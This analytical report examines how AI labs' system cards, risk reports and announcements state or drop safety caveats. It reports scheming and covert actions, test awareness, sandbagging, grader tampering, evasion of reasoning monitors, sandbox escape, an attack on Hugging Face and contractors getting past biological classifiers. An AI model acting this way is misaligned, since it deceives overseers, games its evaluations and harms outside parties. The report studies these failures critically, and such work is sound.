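Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must contribute three units to double the total to four, so progress in methods has to triple. Cotra estimates that it has to speed up by a factor of 2 to 3.

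Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls the result very uncertain, and it could easily be close to the staff's 12 by coincidence.

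### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Readers can examine the benchmark analysis, but METR's conclusions also rested on redacted material. Cotra points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI now drives most of the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, they also include its analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the pace from rising further. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks for the next year, but outsiders cannot check this finding.

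Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much." He conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

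Brinsa writes that METR recorded this reasoning without endorsing it and said that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal." METR tried to reduce this reliance with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's reason is plausible for training metrics and forecasts of future models. Keeping them from competitors may slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

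These redactions should make a careful reader less confident than METR, because the published benchmark analysis alone allows a figure as low as 1.1. The public wording of the August risk report had the opposite effect because it left out a doubt.

### Was the public sentence fair?

There is a good case that the public statement was fair. Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and the company thought the true figure was probably lower. If it had to answer yes or no, "no" was the right summary of what it believed, and it told the public that it had become less confident. METR's later figures don't prove the statement wrong, even for October. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is still below 2.

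The sentence mentioned the number 2 because that was the threshold. The public wording left out how close Anthropic was to it, which readers needed to know to tell whether the company was about to cross it. The framework didn't require AI to account for the entire doubling, and it counted expected doublings as well as observed ones. "Roughly 2" would have been shorter and would have shown readers that the threshold could be judged either crossed or not crossed.

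Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out the doubt, because a competitor can't train a better model by learning that Anthropic's speed-up might exceed 2. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review but apparently let the private wording through, so at least by November it didn't think the wording needed protecting.

The public sentence therefore summarized Anthropic's best guess fairly but was misleading about how close the company was to its threshold. No published evidence shows that anyone meant to mislead. Anthropic shared its doubts with an evaluator that planned to publish, which a company determined to hide them would probably not have done. Still, the public waited nearly twelve weeks for the missing part, while Anthropic was, by METR's estimate, improving its models about twice as fast as before.

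### From "very low" to "low"

In its published assessment, Anthropic wrote that its arguments likely still supported a "very low" rating for misalignment risk, but that "in an abundance of caution we assess risk to be only low." It chose the higher rating because of uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

Mowshowitz agreed with "low" and noticed that Anthropic couldn't have reached "very low" anyway, because the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source. One of Anthropic's supporting claims puts the risk from someone deliberately training misalignment into a model at "low".

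Anthropic (2026) had already corrected an inconsistency between the two labels on 25 June, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary rated alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low", and the company changed the summary to match the body. Seven weeks later, the risk report, which covered Mythos 5 as one of its main models, rated the risk "low" again.

Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that the review called the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports." A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked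 into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that the review rated among the most informative about the model's alignment. According to the review, the company could have published a less specific version.

An AI's review of its own developer's safety report deserves some suspicion, and this one acknowledged the conflict of interest at the start. But these criticisms went against the company's interest, and Anthropic called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, and published the report anyway. The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company," with senior people on both sides. The rating of "low" doesn't reflect that disagreement, though Anthropic did publish the review that mentions it.

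METR's October review of the same section drew only on the internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had engaged them before it announced deeper access for evaluators. They made small changes after the company's feedback, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. They could judge whether the internal report's argument was coherent, but unlike the other reviewer, Anthropic's own model, they couldn't search the company's records for things the report had left out.

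### Eleven months without the filters

The August report also corrected an earlier verdict. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these filters didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often too weakly to stop even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

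Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

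That conclusion is probably right, but the check was least thorough for the red-teaming transcripts. This matters because Anthropic wrote that a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had come from such a person, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three.

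In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took customer data or the models.

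In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" while the filters were off for tens of thousands of people. It later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface." It raised its assessment of the February risk to "low" and said the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

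The February report's "very low" rating was too confident, but probably not because Anthropic softened anything for the public. The report seems to have been written without knowledge of the gap in filtering, so a private version would have contained the same mistake, and comparing the two would not have exposed it. The gap was closed in April, presumably because somebody had found it. For about four months after that, the rating seems to have stood uncorrected in public while at least some people at Anthropic knew that the filters had been off.

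## Do a research paper's caveats survive in system cards and announcements?

A single study is easier to trace from experiment to conclusion than any one of the dozens of results combined in a risk report. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an external evaluator that specialises in testing AI models for deception, published a paper on training models not to scheme. A scheming model pretends to share its developer's goals while secretly pursuing others. Both organisations also wrote posts about the study for a wider audience.

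### The anti-scheming experiment

Today's models don't pursue hidden goals consistently enough to study scheming directly, so OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) counts covert actions as a stand-in. It defines these as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information." The study used two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and a short set of rules that began with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception.

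Hobbhahn (2025), Apollo's chief executive, described the training in his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The models first attempted tasks with access to the rules, and the researchers kept the attempts in which a model both behaved well and reasoned from the rules. They trained the models to reproduce those attempts without seeing the rules. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the models' actions, not their written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well.

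The training tasks covered one kind of misbehaviour, secretly breaking a rule to finish a task that was otherwise impossible. A model could have scored perfectly on these by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly. They then tested the models on 26 quite different evaluations, including ones for sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

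The main caveat is that the models may have learned to recognize tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research's companion post to the paper, reports that o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of samples before anti-scheming training and 4.5% after. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. When the researchers removed statements about being tested from o3's reasoning, the model took more covert actions, and it took fewer when they inserted such statements. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear when a model does not treat a situation as a test.

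The published rates give a rough limit on how much of the drop in covert actions could be due to test awareness that the models put into words. If every sample in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would explain 4.5 points of a 12.6-point drop, or about a third. For o4-mini, it would explain 5.5 points of 8.4, or about two thirds. So stated awareness can't explain the whole effect, which fits Hobbhahn's own guess. But the limit doesn't cover silent awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so, and Apollo counted only explicit statements, such as a remark that this might be a test of honesty.

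### What the two posts left out

The two posts, published on the same day, kept different caveats.

| Caveat | Apollo's post | OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but serious failures remain | Yes | Yes |
| Spotting tests may explain part of the drop | Yes | Yes |
| The findings depend on readable reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Further training slightly weakens the effect | Yes | No |
| A hidden goal planted beforehand can still break through | Yes | No |
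| The researchers didn't try it on a model that resists the training | Yes | No |
| The method is "not sufficient for future models" | Yes | No, though it calls the method "early" |
| Deception in ordinary chats fell only by about half | No | Yes |

OpenAI kept the most important caveat intact, giving it its own section and writing that models might scheme more in realistic situations. The company also included an awkward result that Apollo's post left out. In conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%, and OpenAI wrote that it didn't fully understand why the drop wasn't larger. Readers would learn less from OpenAI's post than from Apollo's about how the method might fail in future, but more about how it performs in ordinary conversations.

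OpenAI did change one important label. Early in its post, it says that covert actions are a proxy for scheming, but further down it reports that o3's "scheming propensity dropped from 13% → 0.4%." The numbers are the same, but the label now refers to scheming itself, which the researchers couldn't measure, and "propensity" suggests a general disposition rather than a rate on particular tests. This is the widening of scope described earlier, here within a single document.

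That change can make a text sound more reassuring or more alarming. If the number measures scheming, OpenAI nearly eliminated scheming, but o3 also used to scheme 13% of the time. The more alarming reading appeared in the trade press, where Datamation's *AI Models Can Now Scheme against Creators, OpenAI Study Reveals* (2025) reported that models were "deliberately hiding their true objectives while pursuing misaligned goals." OpenAI had opened its post with the more careful phrase "behaviors consistent with scheming", and Apollo had found no evidence of models proactively pursuing longer-term misaligned goals.

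Neither post explained how the researchers counted. In his talk three weeks later, Hobbhahn said that about six people had spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged action. They kept only cases that a sceptic would call unambiguously misaligned, and a looser count might double every figure. He called this conservative, which is true as evidence that models misbehave, but a strict count also makes a trained model look safer than a looser one would. With a looser count, the thirtyfold ratio would probably stay about the same, but the remaining 0.4% might be nearer 0.8%.

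### What happened to the caveat later

The study contained an early sign that the problem would grow. During a long reinforcement learning run with no safety training, an experimental OpenAI model's rate of mentioning evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Two days after publication, Hobbhahn argued on Rob Wiblin's podcast that models were learning to recognise tests faster than researchers were improving the tests.

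In July 2026, Apollo reported that the reinforcement learning used on production models makes them more reward-seeking, meaning more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards. If so, their visible misbehaviour can decline without their aims improving.

By September 2026, the caveat about test awareness was severe enough to undercut a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This apparent improvement is larger than the one in 2025, but Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction. That is a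 stronger caveat than in 2025, when test awareness might have explained part of an improvement. The 2025 and 2026 percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a clean trend.

OpenAI printed that judgement in its system card. The launch announcement is a different matter.

### GPT-6 Astra's card and its announcement

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, can be compared with the system card on several points.

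| Subject | System card | Launch announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall alignment | "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" |
| No attacks in a test that tempted Astra to cheat | "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary" | "GPT‑6 Astra did this in 0% of cases" |
| Awareness of being tested | Higher than Sol's, and a limit on what the tests show | Not mentioned in the main text |
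| Harder-to-read reasoning | Found in ordinary tests and in tests that asked Astra to evade monitors | "based on tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring" |

In *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz pointed out the gap in the first row and argued that OpenAI couldn't know whether Astra was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, because it couldn't have run the right tests on a competitor's model. That is slightly too strong, because OpenAI did compare the two on an internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Astra had bad outcomes in 2.4% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. But the claim to lead the world rests on this one in-house test against one rival, since the announcement's other five rows of alignment results have no figure for any Claude model, and none of the six has a figure for Google's Gemini.

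Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more careful on television than his company was in writing. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, he called Astra the company's "most aligned model ever." The system card supports that claim much better than the written one.

The edit in the last row of the table is smaller but hides more. OpenAI uses a second AI model, a monitor, to read Astra's written reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. Deep in the system card, OpenAI reports that this works less well for Astra than for Sol even when nobody asks Astra to hide anything, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning that often leaves out the evidence. It also reports cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor. The card's opening summary describes the findings as "largely based on adversarial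 evaluations," meaning tests that push the model to evade its monitors. The announcement drops the word "largely." A customer who read just the announcement would think the problem arises only when somebody tells the model to hide.

In the announcement, OpenAI did admit that monitoring had become harder and said it took the decline seriously. Axios repeated the caveat at the start of *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), observing that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

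The announcement left out another finding entirely. UK AISI had put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, for instance by submitting malicious code to an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive its developers. This happened in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in reality, and UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments. Even so, the omission is strange, because the announcement says Astra "excels at exercising care, respecting task boundaries."

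### How much do the missing caveats matter?

OpenAI has a decent case that Astra behaves better than Sol. It ran both models on 54,218 tasks replayed from its employees' coding work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a drop of 53%. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the drop was about 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra behaved well only when it noticed a test.

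Mowshowitz still has doubts, since he expects Astra to leave more of its awareness unwritten than Sol does. He also thinks the perfect scores are a bad sign, because a model that stops cheating entirely in exactly the situations where it would certainly be caught may have learned to tell when cheating will work. Transformer quotes a similar worry from Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He suspects that OpenAI is suppressing specific misbehaviours without changing the drives behind them.

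Isaac King objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any number as bad news, and that a result can't be evidence against a model if every possible result would count against it. Mowshowitz replied that he would have welcomed a drop of up to roughly 50–75% in such attempts and would have been suspicious of a larger one. That at least makes his view testable. By his standard, the 53% drop on replayed coding work is encouraging and the zero on the cheating test is suspicious. OpenAI put the zero in the introduction to its announcement and reported the 53% drop only in the safety documents.

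Transformer called the "most aligned" claim irresponsible given what OpenAI knew about the evidence, but credited the company for publishing so many unflattering results. Both judgements seem fair. Nearly everything critics used against the announcement came from the system card.

The card became more cautious after publication. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarised the same seven safety points that open the card, but didn't mention evaluation awareness. The card's alignment point now ends by mentioning "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness." On 9 September, OpenAI also expanded the limitations discussion in the alignment section to say that an absence of failures in tests doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, and recorded the change in a public log. At about the same time, OpenAI's page for business customers, *GPT-6 Astra*, again introduced "the world's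 most intelligent and aligned model."

### An outside reading of Anthropic's card

OpenAI isn't unusual in this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, private evaluation methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula reviewed the documents but didn't rerun the tests, so it has no conflicting scores, and the published ones may well be right.

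Simula's more relevant complaint is that Anthropic disclosed safety setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Tests by UK AISI, included in the card, found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become less resistant to prompt injection, in which outside text hijacks a model's instructions, and worse at handling self-harm risks. Simula saw comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also found that Anthropic provides more information than its competitors about comparisons with other models and about test answers leaking into training data.

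Simula's own summary also omits context, giving the factor of seven without the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would call for a different response than one from 10% to 70%.

### Research notes

Researchers at the labs also publish research notes, which are less formal than papers. Anthropic's alignment team describes its technical blog as a place for notes and early findings that don't warrant a full publication but may still help others. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, asks readers to treat its regular updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

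Such a disclaimer is honest but easy to lose, because it applies to the blog as a whole rather than to any particular sentence. Someone can quote a striking result from a note word for word and still leave out the most important hedge.

It is harder to say whether findings gain certainty when they grow into papers, because there seems to be no systematic comparison of labs' notes with the papers that followed. Some gain would be legitimate, since a paper usually reports more experiments. Selection would also contribute, because a finding that fails later tests probably never becomes a paper.

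In his talk, Hobbhahn said things that researchers may leave out of a polished post. Besides the remark about doubled rates, he said that the training had generalised a little better than he expected, and that it was often unclear from pages of reasoning why a model had acted as it did. He also had a hunch that reinforcement learning teaches models motivated reasoning, in which they start from what they want to do and find an excuse for it, but he said that his team hadn't studied this in detail and that he didn't want to claim too much. When OpenAI raised the same idea in Astra's system card eleven months later, it wrote only that some of the model's wording was "consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning." On this point, the system card was about as cautious as the talk.

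### Evidence from other sciences

A handful of AI documents can't show at which stage claims usually become stronger, but health research has better data. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They treated a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

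| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, after an exaggerated release | News stories with it, after a release without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

At least a third of the universities' press releases were exaggerated before journalists wrote about them. Exaggerated releases didn't clearly attract more coverage, so the universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating.

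The study can't prove that press releases cause exaggerated news, because Sumner and colleagues only observed what people had written. Some findings may tempt scientists, press officers and reporters alike to exaggerate. A scientist who oversells a result to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter, and the story would then be exaggerated whatever the release said. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign cautious and exaggerated releases at random. Sumner and colleagues also judged each release against its paper, so a release that faithfully repeated a paper's overstatement counted as accurate.

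Papers do have that problem. Thelwall, whose comparison of abstracts with discussion sections came up earlier, cites a study of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* that found hedging words became rarer between 1997 and 2021. Counting hedges is a crude measure, so this is only modest evidence that scientists have become more assertive. Thelwall didn't check his language model's ratings against human readers, because he wanted to know how such a model would interpret the text. He worried that an AI system with access only to abstracts would pass their extra confidence on to its users. OpenAI's launch-day safety overview of Astra didn't mention test awareness, so a system that had read only that overview could not have warned its users about it.

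## What do court records and incident investigations add to company accounts?

A lab decides what goes into its system cards and usually has a say in what an evaluator publishes, but it has much less control over sworn testimony, a regulator's subpoena or another company's account of the same accident. OpenAI has faced all three, first over safety checks on models it released in 2023 and 2024, and then over a break-in by its AI agents in July 2026.

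### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its safety framework, which called for human experts and outside auditors to help with testing if the risks were high enough. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week. According to the version in the *Sun Journal*, employees complained about the schedule, and many were dismayed that OpenAI treated the framework as an afterthought, though they still expected the model to pass.

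The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one of the newspaper's anonymous sources: "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that GPT-4o's launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* quotes a more candid representative of the preparedness team, which handles this kind of testing, as calling the timing "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it."

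OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the launch. The card rated the risk low in three of the framework's four areas and medium in the fourth, persuasion. These ratings were low enough for release. The staff had expected this result, but it doesn't resolve their complaint, which was about the process.

The testing process matters even when a model passes. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A thorough test catches 90% of dangerous models, a rushed test catches 60%, and neither ever fails a safe one. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.5% with the thorough test (0.005 / 0.955) and about 2.1% with the rushed one (0.02 / 0.97). A lab could write "the model passed" in both cases, though the remaining risk is about four times as high after the rushed test. Readers who see the result but don't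 know how long the testers had can't tell which test was used.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo need the safety board's approval?

The earlier dispute was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, needed approval from the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that evaluated risky releases. Several people later accused Altman of having been dishonest about whether it did. Much of the evidence came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the company's nonprofit mission and went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

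The strongest evidence is the sworn video deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial* gives a more specific version of her claim, that Altman had falsely said lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the board. Murati could testify directly to what Altman told her, but unless she was present when the lawyers spoke to him, she had to rely on someone else's word for what they said.

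Tasha McCauley, a former director of OpenAI, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Directors don't usually handle launches, so she may have been repeating what others had told her.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also compiled a memo for the directors in 2023 to document what he saw as Altman's lies. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that it included a message in which Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the board's review. Hagey wrote that when Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he hadn't told Altman that. A message from the time is better evidence than a memory, but the screenshots in the memo came largely from Murati, so the memo doesn't add a second independent witness. The lawyer's reply also reached the public second-hand.

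According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Murati's claim was only about review by one board, and a model can skip that review and still go through a lot of testing, so in this case a critic widened the claim. Molo described his version to an expert on nonprofit governance, who said that no board could accept such conduct. The expert was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer isn't evidence that they were.

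Altman and OpenAI contested Musk's case. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. This responds to Musk but doesn't address what Altman told Murati about the lawyers. Musk also had an obvious interest in damaging a competitor, but Murati is harder to dismiss as an enemy. She supported Altman's return in 2023 because she feared the company would otherwise fall apart.

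The trial didn't settle whether Altman misled Murati, because Musk's claims were about the nonprofit mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports.

In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, Murati describes her concern as Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." If she is right, there was false confidence inside OpenAI, and a comparison of internal and public documents could easily miss it because the internal ones would contain the same mistake.

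### The Hugging Face break-in, date by date

The second case is much better documented. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

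| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing yet |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident, make repairs and let testing resume | Nothing yet |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing yet |
| 16 July | OpenAI doesn't know its agents were involved | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
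| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | Nothing new |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads investigators to OpenAI's own agents | Nothing new |
| 21 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI takes responsibility |
| 5 August | The investigation continues | OpenAI staff describe the message boards at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | Some reviews continue | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their own |

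OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, but making it took longer. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down days earlier.

### What changed after the first account

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) labelled its findings preliminary. It admitted that its models were responsible, that it had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test, and that the models had escaped an environment meant to contain them. But it stated some details more firmly than a day or two of investigation could justify.

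The clearest example is the models' motive for breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were hyperfocused on solving ExploitGym, and that they had broken in to get the solutions. Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they hadn't earned. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. OpenAI's August post also says that most agents already had the answer, and that the real scorer never made the check they were trying to beat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

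The first account was therefore too confident, but the mistake didn't obviously help OpenAI. An agent is cheating whether it looks for answers or tries to corrupt the grading, and trying to corrupt the grading arguably sounds worse.

The first account also made OpenAI's product look worse than it should have by naming GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, alongside "an even more capable pre-release model." Redwood Research later estimated that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. On 28 July, OpenAI clarified that the other model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

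OpenAI was slower to disclose what had happened on its own systems. On 21 July the company said that the models had moved through its research environment to reach the internet. Fifteen days later, at Black Hat, its staff disclosed that agents had used message boards in training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure had continued after 13 July. The 26 August post added that agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. According to a further OpenAI account, five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Outsiders learned of this about four months later, when Mowshowitz quoted the account in November.

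On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as what it had shared about Hugging Face. The sentence introduces a passage about other companies' services, and OpenAI may have meant only those. If it also meant its own systems, the statement is hard to reconcile with agents having had full control of a research cluster nine days earlier.

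### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI published its technical report and its blog post on the same day, but worded one claim differently. In the report, as Forlini quotes it, OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have," conceding a failure and not just that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI was therefore blunter in the blog post, which presumably reached far more people than the 37-page report.

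OpenAI also makes a claim in the post with too little doubt. It says that if its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning had been running in July, the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used such monitors elsewhere but not on these tests. It also says it improved its monitor's ability to catch this type of behaviour "using the hindsight of our investigation." If the current system includes those improvements, its ability to catch this incident doesn't show how well it would catch a different one, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not look like this one.

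### What METR could check

METR's report is the only published investigation by outsiders who worked inside OpenAI. Cotra and another METR researcher, along with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days there over three visits. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. From these they found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had planned a single visit, but it invited the team back twice and supplied a broader set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps.

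METR said each transcript was so long that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning from the transcripts, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR paraphrased some of the rest and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

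METR also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It wrote that it was aware a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions, but its account suggests that an evaluator's wording can also depend on who will read it.

The biggest limit on METR's investigation was its scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of METR's data came from the last week. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's systems and the company's own investigation, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. METR could therefore report a lot about what the agents did, but very little about what OpenAI's staff had known. OpenAI's own account is the public's only source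 on the late May warning and the 5 July incident.

### From explaining July to promising containment

OpenAI's later publications were more about other incidents and new safeguards than about July. On 16 September, it disclosed six more incidents and announced a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its new containment. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Given these findings, "isolated" is best read as a description of OpenAI's goal.

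The document of 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers safeguards from training to public release and has a section on incident response and disclosure. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the main commitments: training runs offline, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order.

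The 35 seconds is the most precise number in these accounts, but it only covers the time after somebody gives the order to stop, which hardly mattered in July. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the test runs until July 19, about eight days after the attack on Hugging Face started, because it hadn't noticed the attack. The promise of an automatic stop is more relevant, but it depends on the monitoring being switched on and working.

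OpenAI's description for policymakers is also a little gentler than its August post. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company writes that the agents got past the intended boundaries "despite existing controls." That is true of the sandbox, but the August post also explains that some of OpenAI's most useful controls, including its reasoning monitors, were not running on these tests.

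### California's lawsuit

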